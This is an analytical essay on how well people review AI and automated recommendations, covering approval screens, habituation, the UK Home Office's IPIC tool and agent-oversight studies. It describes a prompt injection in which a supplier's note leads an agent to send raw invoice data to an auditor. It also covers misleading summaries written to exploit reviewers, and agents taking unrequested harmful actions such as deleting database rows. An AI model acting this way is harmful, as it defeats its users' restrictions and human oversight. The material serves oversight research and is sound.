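A template can offer the right options and still make one of them harder to choose. The UK Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to recommend what officials should do next about people subject to immigration control. In a decision notice from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, the Home Office explains that a "business rule" includes or excludes conditions to produce a recommendation. IPIC uses fixed rules rather than machine learning, but the caseworkers who use it face the same kind of choice as Alice. The stakes are far higher for them, because a recommendation can lead to someone's detention or removal from the country.

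Most of what outsiders know about the screen comes from training guides, an impact assessment and part of a pilot evaluation, which the Home Office released in redacted form after freedom of information requests. Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment* (2024) first drew attention to how the tool treats the two answers. The campaign group's formal complaint to the regulator, *Submissions to the Information Commissioner’s Office* (2025), then quoted the documents at length.

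Accepting a recommendation is the only response that doesn't require a reason. In the version that prepares people for removal, a caseworker who rejects a recommendation must choose an entry from a menu headed "why do you want to reject this case", and can add an explanation. The caseworker also has to update other Home Office systems so that IPIC doesn't recommend the same person again. Caseworkers must also give a reason for putting a case on hold.

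According to the training material, the reasons are meant to help find problems in the rules or the data, which is a sensible purpose. But they can reveal only the problems that caseworkers catch, because the Home Office gets no explanation to examine when a caseworker wrongly accepts a recommendation. Even the reasons it does collect may not be very informative. The pilot evaluation found that users chose "not listed" disproportionately often, and it recommended changing the menu.

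Privacy International also objects that caseworkers have 20 days to change a rejection but only five to change an acceptance. This is weaker evidence of a nudge, because an accepted case presumably has to move on to the next step. Still, the shorter deadline gives officials less time to correct mistakes that could lead to a wrongful removal.

The Home Office's evaluation noted an "increased accepted rate" compared with earlier systems. Privacy International takes this as a sign that the department knew of the risk of rubber-stamping. That may be right, but acceptance would also rise if IPIC's recommendations were better than the old ones. To separate the effect of rubber-stamping from that of better recommendations, the Home Office could give some caseworkers a screen on which accepting and rejecting a recommendation took equal work.

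Experiments with cookie banners come closer to isolating the effect of effort. Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2024), in *Data Sharing and Website Competition*, had people install a browser extension that randomly varied the design of the banners they saw. People accepted all cookies more than half the time even when the design didn't push them to. The most effective manipulative design tested hid the other options behind one extra click.

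In *Multiple Purposes, Multiple Problems*, Machuletz and Böhme (2019) found that people shown a default button accepted cookies for more purposes than a control group did. They were also worse at recalling what they had chosen and regretted it more often. Most people care little about cookies and have no professional duty to refuse them, so the effect on a caseworker could well be smaller. But if one click changes people's answers, having to use a menu and a second database might too.

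The shop could make both answers take one click and preselect neither. It could then ask Alice to explain a random sample of her decisions, including approvals. Requiring a sentence for every approval would also balance the effort, but with 198 good refunds a day, she would probably soon start pasting the same sentence each time.

The complaint also covers another Home Office tool, the Electronic Monitoring Review Tool, which recommends whether a person on immigration bail should keep a GPS ankle tag or switch to a handheld tracker. Under its training materials, caseworkers should consider whether tracking is proportionate at all. Yet, according to Privacy International, the tool never recommends ending tracking, and the forms it generates include no standard text for doing so. During three months in which the Home Office used the tool in every case, reviews ended tracking in 0.9% of cases.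 That figure doesn't show that the form was responsible, since nearly all of those people may have needed tracking. But a caseworker who thought someone didn't need it would have had to work around the template.

### Does a constant appearance stop people looking?

After a day or two with a fixed template, Alice knows where to find the price and no longer has to read the labels. She can compare two refunds line by line, and the shop can compare her decisions with a colleague's. But at 200 refunds a day, she sees the same screen 1,000 times in a five-day week, and that much repetition strongly encourages habituation.

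The best evidence on appearance comes from security warnings. *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, 2015) describes an experiment in which people looked at repeated warnings during functional MRI, which tracks brain activity through blood flow. Activity in visual processing areas dropped sharply after only the second exposure (relayed in Schneier, 2015, *How We Become Habituated to Security Warnings on Computers*). The researchers also designed a "polymorphic" warning, which keeps changing its appearance and resisted habituation substantially better than conventional warnings, both in the scanner and in a second experiment that used mouse movements to estimate attention.

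*From Warning to Wallpaper* appears to describe the same two experiments, a scanner study with 25 participants and a mouse study with 80. Participants in the mouse study worked on their own computers and saw the four variations that had performed best in the scanner study.

Less brain activity may only mean that a reviewer knows the layout and needs less visual effort to read it, which is the benefit a fixed template should provide. Brain scans alone can't distinguish a reviewer who has become efficient from one who has stopped looking, so it's more important to know what reviewers do next.

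Two later studies followed people for longer. Vance, Kirwan and colleagues (2017), in *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs*, found that varied warnings kept their advantage throughout a five-day experiment. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning out security warnings*, combined a five-day laboratory experiment with a three-week field experiment. In the laboratory, attention declined over the week but partly recovered between workdays. In the field experiment, people saw privacy permission warnings as they installed apps on their mobile devices, which the researchers required them to do, according to BYU News. People heeded the standard warnings substantially less as the three weeks went on. Adherence to the varied warnings declined much more slowly and was still high at the end.

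The field experiment gives the strongest of these results because it measured behaviour over several weeks. But heeding more warnings doesn't necessarily mean judging refunds better. If a changing screen made Alice more suspicious of everything, she might catch the two bad refunds but also reject dozens of good ones.

People can also respond automatically to a screen they have never seen if it resembles ones they have. In *Trained to accept?* (2010), Böhme and Köpsell showed 80,000 users of an online privacy tool a consent dialog, which they varied in a 2 × 2 × 3 design with 12 versions. They used response times and visits to the online help to judge whether people were thinking about their answer. The more the dialog resembled an end-user licence agreement, the legal text that people click through to install software, the more blindly users accepted it. Polite requests and button labels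 stressing that the choice was voluntary made users less likely to consent.

They infer that years of licence agreements had trained people to click "accept". The experiment varied the dialog but not people's past experience with such agreements, so this explanation is less certain than the effect. The shop still has a reason not to make the template look like an ordinary pop-up with an "OK" button. A button reading "Refund 480.00 dollars" at least repeats the amount that Alice needs to question.

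### Fixed fields with changing emphasis

The shop might be able to keep the advantages of a template while varying its colour, size or highlighting. The fields would stay in the same order with the same labels, so Alice could still find the price and notice a missing check.

Random variation would be closest to the polymorphic warnings. Alice might see the target highlighted on one refund and the evidence on the next, whether or not either had an error. She could learn to ignore highlights that carry no information, and they could distract her from a real error. The software could instead highlight unusual entries, such as a refund ten times the price paid, which would make the changes worth noticing. But Alice might come to treat a screen with no highlights as safe, and the shop needs her most for the errors that the software misses.

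The warning experiments don't show which of these would work, or whether either is necessary. A security warning repeats much the same message each time, whereas the amounts, customers and reasons in a refund template change with each request. That variety might be enough to hold Alice's attention. But if nearly every refund is fine, she may learn to approve requests regardless of the entries.

No one has tested whether varied emphasis helps reviewers catch more bad AI recommendations. A suitable experiment would randomly assign reviewers to a constant template, random highlighting or highlighting of unusual values, and put known bad refunds in the queue with payment disabled. It would need to record catches, false rejections and time per decision. It would also need to run for thousands of decisions, because a new colour scheme could easily help at first but become as familiar as the old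 one within a month.

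## What evidence a reviewer needs to judge a recommendation

Highlighting a field helps only if the field contains something the reviewer can judge. Many approval prompts in coding tools show the command an agent wants to run but not what the command will do. A prompt for "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code that file contains.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examines 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files. Zhong and colleagues judged that the user's part in approving actions contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, which they coded as "uninformative approval", the prompt didn't give the user enough information to decide. Some reports belong to both groups. People rarely post about approvals that went well, so these counts can't show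 how often approval fails.

In another example, Codex asks permission to run a long line of code that checks for a file, substitutes some text and searches the result. The command only changes "hello" to "replaced" in one file, and a sentence saying so would have been shorter. Short commands can hide more, as when "cargo build", the usual way to compile a Rust program, also runs a script in a malicious add-on that copies the user's login key.

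Zhong and colleagues' file system lets the agent run the command but keeps its changes apart from the real files. The user then sees which files the agent created, modified, renamed or deleted, and either commits the changes or discards them. Discarding changes can't undo the reading of a secret, so the software asks the user before the agent opens a sensitive file. In eight of 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents that could see these effects reversed the damage themselves. In the other three, the changes looked to the agent like part of the job, and they stayed staged for the user to reject. Those changes would probably be the hardest for a person to spot as well.

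The shop can't rehearse a payment in this way, so its software has to predict the effect from the request and its own records. For an email, the exact text and the recipient show the reviewer most of the effect. In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), 20 computer science students used an agent for five everyday tasks. They trusted the agent least when the task was emailing a professor (3.10 out of 5), and this was also the task where they most wanted it to ask first (4.65). Students regretted actions that the agent took without a preview, even when they rated the result a success. This is good evidence that people want previews, but people who want a preview may still not read it well.

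### When the next step looks harmless

Even a full description of the action may not be enough. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which an agent reconciles invoices from suppliers for a user, who has told it that the outside auditor should receive only summary totals. The agent follows instructions hidden in one supplier's note, copies raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, and asks to send it to the auditor. The user has approved this recipient, the agent may send email, and the file name is unremarkable, but the file's history shows that it contains data the user told the agent not to send.

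Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation, because the reviewer can recognise it only by connecting the request to earlier steps. A local violation, such as sending money to a prohibited recipient, is visible in the request itself. Their approval screen, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, follows four principles, which work like this for the invoices:

1. Restate what the user asked for. The restriction to summary totals appears at the top in the user's own words, so the reviewer doesn't have to remember it.
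2. Show the exact action. The tool, file and recipient come from a monitor that records what the agent does, never from the agent's description. If any of them changes after the review, the software checks again.
3. State the combined consequence. A sentence above the buttons explains that the attachment "was built from raw invoice rows" and that sending it would transfer it to the auditor. It doesn't call this a violation, which is for the reviewer to decide.
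4. Let the reviewer check every claim. The screen highlights the two earlier events behind the sentence, and the reviewer can open them. Gaps in the record appear as gaps.

The example also shows that a good consequence statement is hard to write. A file of real totals would also be "built from raw invoice rows", since totals come from adding up the rows, so the reviewer still needs to open the events or the file to find out whether the agent added the rows or copied them.

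### Four screens for the same decisions

Hossain and colleagues tested the design on 80 unpaid volunteers recruited through social media, assigning 20 to each of four screens. The first was a conventional prompt with a short description of the action. The second added the exact arguments, such as the file and the recipient. The third added the user's original authorisation and a complete log of events in time order. The fourth was the ledger, which reorganised the facts from the third around the consequence.

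After two practice trials, each volunteer made 12 decisions about email and calendars, cloud documents or purchasing. Six of the 12 proposals violated the user's instructions. Across all 960 decisions, the results were:

| Screen | Unsafe proposals approved | Benign proposals approved | Comprehension score | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 seconds |
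| Exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 seconds |
| Authorisation and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 seconds |
| Same facts, organised by consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 seconds |

The catch rate rose from 45.0% with the conventional prompt to 75.8% with the ledger. Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts, which reduced unsafe approvals from 66 of 120 on the first screen to 39 on the third. Reorganising the facts reduced them further, to 29.

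After adjusting for the type of task, its length and its place in the session, Hossain and colleagues estimate that the ledger reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log. Their 95% credible interval, the range in which their model puts the true difference with 95% probability, runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so the ledger may be no better than the log at preventing unsafe approvals. They had not registered the analysis in advance and describe it as exploratory.

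The evidence that the ledger saves time is slightly stronger. It saved an estimated 5.4 seconds per decision compared with the log, with an interval from 0.1 to 11.0 seconds. Volunteers found the ledger and the log about equally demanding, and both much more demanding than the conventional prompt.

The results give little support to the idea that the ledger helps by connecting earlier steps. If it does, it should help most with cumulative violations. Volunteers approved 22 of 80 cumulative violations with the ledger and 29 of 80 with the log, a difference of about 9 percentage points. The difference was nearly as large for local violations, which have no history to connect: 7 of 40 with the ledger and 10 of 40 with the log, or 7.5 points. With either screen, volunteers approved 7 of 30 violations that depended on a chain of several steps. These groups are small and they overlap. Having the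 restriction and the action close together might matter just as much as connecting the history.

The third screen added the authorisation and the log together, so the study also leaves open how much each contributed to the improvement. Restating a restriction takes one line, whereas a log of 12 steps takes much longer to read. If the line alone accounts for most of the improvement, a designer could put the log behind a link. A fifth screen, with the arguments and the authorisation but no log, would have tested this.

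### What more evidence costs

Volunteers with fuller screens also turned down more legitimate requests. The false rejection rate rose from 8.3% with the conventional prompt to 14.2% with the ledger. In the study, where half the proposals were unsafe, this was a small price. Applied to the shop's 198 good refunds and 2 bad ones, the same rates would mean:

| Screen | Bad refunds caught per day | Good refunds refused per day | Time for 200 decisions |
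|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | 0.9 | 16.5 | 54 minutes |
| Consequence screen | 1.5 | 28 | 1 hour 51 minutes |

Over five days, Alice would stop about three more bad refunds with the better screen, but she would also wrongly refuse 58 more customers and spend nearly five more hours on reviews. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the size of the bad refunds. The rates would probably change, since a reviewer who expects nearly every refund to be fine is likely to reject fewer refunds, both good and bad.

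*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes another experiment in which people often approved actions that went too far. Participants approved 40% of the overreaching actions they saw in permission prompts in one group, 46% in a second and 67% in a third. People in the third group had written their own permission policies and saw prompts only for the actions that those policies sent to them. The groups therefore weren't judging the same mix of actions, so the third group's higher rate doesn't show that writing a policy made people careless.

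### Who writes the consequence statement

The volunteers in the four-screen study saw only correct consequence statements. In use, the monitor has to work out the consequences itself. It does so by tracking where each file came from. If an agent writes a new file *z*′ after reading *z*₁ to *z*ₖ, the monitor assumes that

*L*(*z*′) ⊇ *L*(*z*₁) ∪ … ∪ *L*(*z*ₖ)

where *L* is the set of sources from which a file descends. Report.csv thus inherits the raw invoice rows, even if the agent renames it or copies it twice. The rule errs on the side of caution, because the agent may have read a file without using anything in it.

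The monitor then returns a verdict of "allowed", "violation" or "unknown". In a separate test on 120 violations, it detected 107, missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. It also raised false alerts on five of 120 benign requests. Its success depended heavily on comparing actions with what the user had forbidden. Without that comparison, it detected 30 of 80 cumulative violations instead of 69, and its false alerts tripled to 15. At least for software, general warnings that an action is "sensitive" are evidently a poor substitute for the user's own restriction.

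The monitor recognised most violations, while people who saw a correct account of the consequences still approved about a quarter of violations. The two tests used different cases, so the rates aren't directly comparable. Still, when the monitor classifies an action as a definite violation, blocking it seems better than describing it to a reviewer and relying on them to reject it. Hossain and colleagues used the monitor to block violations and every action it classified as unknown. With two small language models, unsafe actions fell from 52 to 6 and from 58 to 7 in 120 runs each. Each model completed four fewer legitimate tasks out of 120.

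Reviewers' time is better spent on the unknown cases, provided that the screen shows what is missing. These cases become common when the monitor has only partial records. Under that condition, it detected only 51 of the 80 cumulative violations, and blocking every unknown case cut the completion of legitimate tasks to 76.7%.

A wrong summary could do more harm than no summary. If an attacker can influence the text, the reviewer will see a reassuring account of a harmful action. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites work in which Google DeepMind anticipates such attacks, with harmless-looking summaries that exploit reviewers' automation bias. Hossain and colleagues propose testing reviewers with deliberately wrong or incomplete statements.

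### Faster checking and false confidence

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three studies of 12 people each, all employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web and displays a trace, a running account of its steps with screenshots. In the first study, participants gave the agent three tasks and checked its work. One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six, the agent had estimated the child's price because it couldn't find the real one. Only three of those six participants noticed, and none of the three found the right answer.

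The second study compared three ways of summarising a finished trace. A flowchart showed the agent's steps, a cited summary linked its statements to screenshots, and a specification listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognised this 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the cited summary and 65% with the specification. The tasks differed between designs, so easier questions may explain some of the gap. The specification was also the slowest to use, at almost nine minutes per task.

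Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. A reasonable-looking process is a poor test of the answer, because an agent can take sensible steps and still misread a price. A flowchart with a box for "find the child's price" looks the same whether the agent found the price or guessed it, but a list of assumptions can show that the price is an estimate.

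For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built the specification into the full trace. Each requirement had a green check mark, a yellow question mark or a red cross, with links to the relevant text and screenshots. Participants judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary trace. Half the answers were wrong.

Participants were right 77% of the time with the new interface (37 of 48 answers) and 73% with the old one (35 of 48). When they correctly spotted an error, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new interface and 271 with the old one, although with so few people the interval for this effect includes zero. When they missed an error, they were more confident with the new interface (4.8 on a seven-point scale, against 3.6), but the interval for that difference only just excludes zero. The study is too small to establish any of these effects firmly,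 but it gives a reason not to judge an interface by how fast or how confident its users are.

The check marks may be part of the problem. The researchers added them by hand, based on the agent's own reasoning. If that reasoning wrongly treated a requirement as met, the participant saw a green check mark. In the ledger, this information came from a monitor that did not use the agent's account, and participants' confidence matched their accuracy slightly better with the ledger than with the log. This is another reason for the shop's own software to fill in the checks.

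People can also gather plenty of evidence and still miss the piece they need. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes 36 people overseeing agents whose work contained silent defects, which produced no visible failure. They ran tests and inspected outputs but never produced the evidence that would have exposed the defect. Their confidence was about the same on every task, but their success at finding defects varied widely. Alice could make the same mistake by opening the customer's message, reading the order history and confirming the address without comparing 480 dollars with 48.

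### When an explanation helps

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested whether explaining an AI system's recommendations helps people make better decisions. The study recruited 1,626 people from an online marketplace for small jobs. The tasks were to judge whether beer and book reviews were positive or negative, and to answer logic questions from a law school admission test. Earlier studies had often used an AI system much more accurate than the participants, so any feature that made people agree with it would have improved their results. Bansal and colleagues chose questions on which people and the AI system were about equally accurate.

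On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI system 84%. People who saw the system's suggestion and confidence were right 89% of the time, compared with 88% for those who also saw the words behind the suggestion highlighted. The pattern was similar in the other tasks, and explanations written by a person instead of software made no significant difference.

The overall figures combine two opposite effects. Explanations tended to make people more likely to accept a suggestion whether it was right or wrong, so accuracy rose when the suggestion was right and fell when it was wrong. That is a problem for a reviewer whose purpose is to catch errors. The exception was the book reviews, where explanations helped people reject wrong suggestions, perhaps because most of those errors were obvious to them anyway.

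Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits. If checking an explanation takes as much work as doing the task, many will accept the AI's answer unchecked. In their experiments, 731 people chose which of four exits led out of a maze, with help from a simulated AI system that was right 80% of the time. Some saw only the suggested exit, while others also saw the route to it drawn on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall.

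The route reduced over-reliance, the share of wrong suggestions that people accepted, in the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 grids, but made no difference in small and medium ones. Vasconcelos and colleagues had expected an improvement in medium mazes too, so an explanation may have to save a lot of effort before it changes behaviour. Further experiments supported the general account, as explanations that were easier to check reduced over-reliance more, and so did paying people more for correct answers.

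In the mazes, the explanation for a wrong exit also always contained visible proof of the error, because no valid route led there. Most recommendations lack this advantage. In the beer reviews, software could find favourable words to highlight even in a review that was negative overall. Likewise, a true story about a broken kettle can accompany a refund that is ten times too high. Comparing the refund with the price paid would reveal that error, as a wall across the route did in the mazes.

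### Doctors and drafted replies

The same difficulty arises when the recommendation is a piece of writing. In a simulation described in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (Biro and colleagues, 2025), primary care doctors reviewed AI-drafted replies to patients, some of which contained planted errors. According to a summary by Epocrates, a medical reference service, the doctors submitted 35% to 45% of the erroneous drafts unedited, and 13 to 15 participants failed to address the errors adequately. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that the doctors missed two thirds of the erroneous messages on average. Together, these figures imply that about 20 doctors took part.

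They also imply that doctors edited about a quarter of the erroneous drafts without correcting the error. An organisation that treated every edit as a sign of careful review would count those as successes. The doctors' own opinions would have been equally misleading, since 75% considered the drafts safe and 80% agreed that they reduced mental workload. A simulation with so few doctors can't establish the miss rate in ordinary practice, where doctors know many of their patients and a mistake could hurt one of them. But the doctors were judging material in their own field, so a lack of expertise probably doesn't explain the misses.

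A fluent draft presents conclusions without the facts behind them. To check a sentence about a patient's dose, a doctor needs to see the current prescription, preferably beside the sentence. Links to the record would make this easier, but they would lead only to documents the software had used, and not to a recent blood test it had overlooked. A participant in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' second study similarly complained that citations kept users on the path the agent had taken.

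Longer drafts don't solve the problem either. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* followed 122 physicians at UC San Diego Health. Access to drafts was associated with longer reading times and longer replies, but no change in the time spent replying. The physicians still valued the drafts as a compassionate starting point. Shryock, in *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one*, reports on a Dartmouth University analysis of 146,000 real patient-doctor conversations. AI drafts often ran too long, omitted follow-up questions and included irrelevant or inaccurate medical details, which the doctor had to find and remove.

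### What earns its reading time

An entry on the screen is useful if it would probably look different for a bad recommendation than for a good one. Probability theory makes this precise:

odds of a bad refund after reading = odds before × P(entry | bad) / P(entry | good)

At the shop, the odds that a refund is bad are 1 to 99 before Alice reads the reason. Suppose 95% of bad refunds come with a believable reason, and so do 95% of good ones. The fraction is then 1, so reading a believable reason doesn't change the probability that the refund is bad. Now suppose the refund exceeds the price paid in half of the bad cases and in one good case out of 500, when the shop also refunds postage. The fraction is then 250, and seeing that the refund exceeds the price raises the probability that it is bad from 1% to about 72%. Alice can compare the two amounts in a couple of seconds.

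By this standard, the main screen should show the exact action and its predicted effect next to the instruction or rule that limits them. It should also show the one or two facts from the shop's own records that would contradict a bad request. Failed checks, checks that nobody ran and assumptions the agent had to make should appear too, because each indicates where an error could be. The screen should include the history only when the danger lies there, as with the invoice rows, and should summarize it in a sentence with links to the events.

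The agent's description of its sensible plan, its argument for the recommendation and a complete log mostly give the reviewer more to read. They can still be one click away. Alice may need the log for an unusual case, and an auditor may need it later, but reading it for all 200 refunds would leave her less time for the two that matter. A single line could replace a long list of passed checks, as long as it includes how many checks ran and which did not.

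The shop can estimate these fractions from past refunds whose outcomes it knows, but only for errors it has already discovered. A new kind of error may leave every entry looking normal, so Alice should also be able to open records the agent never consulted.

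## How the catch rate changes as approvals accumulate

Comparing a refund with the price paid takes Alice a couple of seconds, but she has to do it 200 times a day. The volunteers who compared four approval screens made only 12 decisions each, so their results can't show whether she would still be checking on the 180th refund, or after a year in the job. To find out, researchers can plant bad recommendations at different points in a long run of approvals, or follow the same reviewers for months.

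### One dangerous command per tester

Anthropic took the first approach in its experiment with 1,053 paid testers. A research vendor had hired them for a coding study, and they knew they were being evaluated but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the dangerous command replaced the text of an ordinary prompt. Approving it did no harm, because only the text on the screen had changed.

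The catch rates of 13.6% for the testers and 89% for the automated check don't show how far the two overlapped. Anthropic also reports that the check blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and that testers refused six that the check allowed. The rest of the table follows from the totals by subtraction:

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
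| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) accepted Anthropic's main point but noted that the check still let 11% of the commands through. The human testers caught only 6 of those 116 commands, or about 5%, compared with 15% of the commands that the check blocked. Adding a tester to the check would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

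Testers also did worse later in a session. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. The check's catch rate stayed flat. If the same rates applied to the shop's two bad refunds a day, Alice would catch about one every three days at 17% and one every ten days at 5%.

This decline is less certain than the overall catch rate. Each tester saw one dangerous command, so the 17% and the 5% come from different people. If the experimenters had chosen the command's position at random, and everyone had stayed long enough to reach it, the two groups should have been alike except in how many prompts they had answered. Anthropic doesn't say whether the position was random. The testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the fastest clickers, who would have missed the command at the fifth prompt too.

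Anthropic also doesn't give the group sizes. If 40 testers saw the command after 50 prompts, 5% is two people, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 17%, which includes the early rate. With 200 testers, the interval would run from about 3% to 9%, and chance would be unlikely to explain the drop.

The overall catch rate is also uncertain, because it was measured in a test environment and Anthropic has an interest in the result. The company has some evidence from real work. It had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety software had flagged. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% of sessions with the automated check. This suggests that people miss serious harm in their own projects too. The comparison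 can't be used to calculate a catch rate, though, because flagged sessions aren't typical and people who choose to approve actions by hand may be doing riskier work.

Testers missed about 83 of every 100 dangerous commands early in a session and 95 later. Even if the catch rate really fell that much, the extra prompts account for only about 12 of the 95 misses. A reviewer in Alice's position who performed like these testers would still miss about five of every six bad refunds, even with a fully restorative break every 40 refunds.

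Reviewers may be inattentive even early in a session. Professional testers may have clicked through thousands of similar prompts in earlier jobs, and some may have stopped reading within the first ten prompts of the session. But the people who approved so many overreaching actions in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* had no background in software, and their whole simulated day had only 18 actions.

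### Why a 97% approval rate doesn't show inattention

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. In August, it gave the figure as 97%. The share that users refused had thus fallen from 7% to 3%, and it is tempting to conclude that people had become less careful. The same two figures also fit quite different accounts of what happened, as these invented rates show:

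| What changed | Base rate | Catch rate | False rejection rate | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent proposed fewer bad actions | 7% → 3% | 100% → 100% | 0% → 0% | 93% → 97% |
| Users missed more bad actions | 7% → 7% | 100% → 43% | 0% → 0% | 93% → 97% |
| Users refused fewer good actions | 1% → 1% | 50% → 50% | 6.6% → 2.5% | 93% → 97% |

Only the middle row describes a loss of attention. The bottom row describes an improvement, since users refuse fewer harmless commands and still catch as many bad ones. The top row is also plausible, because Anthropic released more capable models between the two reports.

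The mix of actions that users are asked to approve also changes over time, because they can write rules that let Claude Code run certain commands without approval. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active command-line users had written such a rule for shell commands by June 2026, and the share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts turned off.

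If users exempt only commands that they would always approve, the approval rate for the remaining prompts should fall. For example, a user who approves 93 of 100 prompts and then exempts 50 routine ones would approve 43 of the remaining 50, or 86%. The reported rate rose instead, which is a little suspicious. But many users wrote rules broad enough to cover any Python program, and such a rule exempts dangerous commands along with safe ones. A user with a rule like that might have a good approval record because the worst commands never appear in it.

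People's own accounts leave it unclear what an approval means. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*. How closely they checked an agent depended on their trust in it, the importance of the task, the consequences of the action and how much time they had. Someone who approves the same kind of request ten times may trust the agent with it, or may be trying to finish before a deadline. Salerno and colleagues therefore advise against software that treats repeated approval as a stable preference.

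Experienced Claude Code users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often, according to Anthropic usage figures relayed in Resilient Cyber's newsletter article *the human in the loop illusion*. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval about 20% of the time, compared with over 40% by 750 sessions. New users interrupted the agent in roughly 5% of turns, and experienced users in roughly 9%. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites the same pattern as a sign that approval habits change with experience. An experienced user who approves everything may still be watching, although an interruption can come too late to stop a payment or a deletion.

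The interviews in *Looks Fine to Me* revealed no single behaviour that reliably distinguished effective from ineffective oversight. Planting known errors, as Anthropic did, avoids this problem because whoever planted the error knows the right answer. Mitchell and colleagues call missed planted errors direct evidence of degraded judgement.

### Seven months of reviewing AI-written code

Anthropic's sessions were short. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tracks individual reviewers over a longer period on GitHub, the site where many programmers share and review code. Coding agents there submit pull requests, which are proposed changes that a project's maintainers can merge or turn down. Yu and colleagues chronologically ordered the reviews of each of 400 people who had reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests. The data cover 11,429 reviews over about seven months,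 mostly in 2025.

A reviewer on GitHub can approve a change, request changes or just comment. The table compares the first tenth of people's reviews with the last tenth, except for waiting time, where it compares the first half with the second:

| Measure | Earliest reviews | Latest reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
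| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |
| Median time from submission to review | 3.9 hours | 13.5 hours |

The rise in approvals looks smaller between the first and second halves, from 30.1% to 36.8%, because the largest changes were at the beginning and end. About 52% of reviewers became more approving, 28% became less approving and the rest didn't change.

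Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is habituation under a growing workload, because the reviewers whose approvals rose most also tended to cut their comments most. They argue that reviewers who had merely learned to trust the agents would have approved more but inspected just as closely. But comments are a poor measure of inspection, because a reviewer who reads good code carefully has little to say about it. Better code would also produce more approvals and fewer comments.

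The waiting time is just as hard to interpret, because it runs from the submission of the change to the review and so includes the hours when nobody was reading it. A reviewer who took 13.5 hours to respond may have spent two minutes or an hour reading. Yu and colleagues suggest that reviewers had built up a backlog or were giving routine agent-written changes low priority.

The approval rate could also rise because pull requests go through fewer rounds of review. The rate here is a share of reviews, not of pull requests, so a reviewer who comments twice before approving has an approval rate of one in three. If the same reviewer later comments only once before approving, the rate rises to one in two, even if the project merges the same changes. Fewer rounds could mean either less scrutiny or that the agent needed fewer corrections.

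To test whether reviewers had become more lenient in general, Yu and colleagues collected 11,415 reviews of human-written changes in the same projects. In January 2025, reviewers approved agents' code 30.7% of the time and human-written code 37.8% of the time. By June, the rate for human-written code had fallen to 29.1%, and the rate for agents was about ten points higher. General leniency should have raised both rates. But this comparison can't separate habituation to agents from a justified belief that their code had improved, since either would raise the rate for agents alone. It also uses monthly totals rather than following the same reviewers across both kinds of code.

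Two other checks are weaker than they seem. Pull requests didn't get shorter over the period, but code can improve without getting shorter. A statistical model attributed the rise to each reviewer's experience and almost none of it to the calendar date. But each reviewer's experience increases with the date, and a median of 17 reviews per reviewer is little data for separating their effects.

The main gap, which Yu and colleagues acknowledge, is that they didn't measure whether the agents' code got better. If it did, approving more of it was reasonable. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) partly fills this gap using the same collection of pull requests. Kraishan followed merged changes for 90 days and looked for later commits that appeared to undo them. Such commits followed 11.5% of human-written changes, 6.1% of those by OpenAI's Codex, 12.5% of those by GitHub Copilot and 14.5%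 of those by Devin. On this measure, reviewers weren't obviously wrong to treat most agents' code much like a colleague's. But Kraishan gives no trend over time, so these figures don't show whether reviewers' later approvals were worse than their earlier ones. A much better test would compare how often early and late approvals by the same people were reversed.
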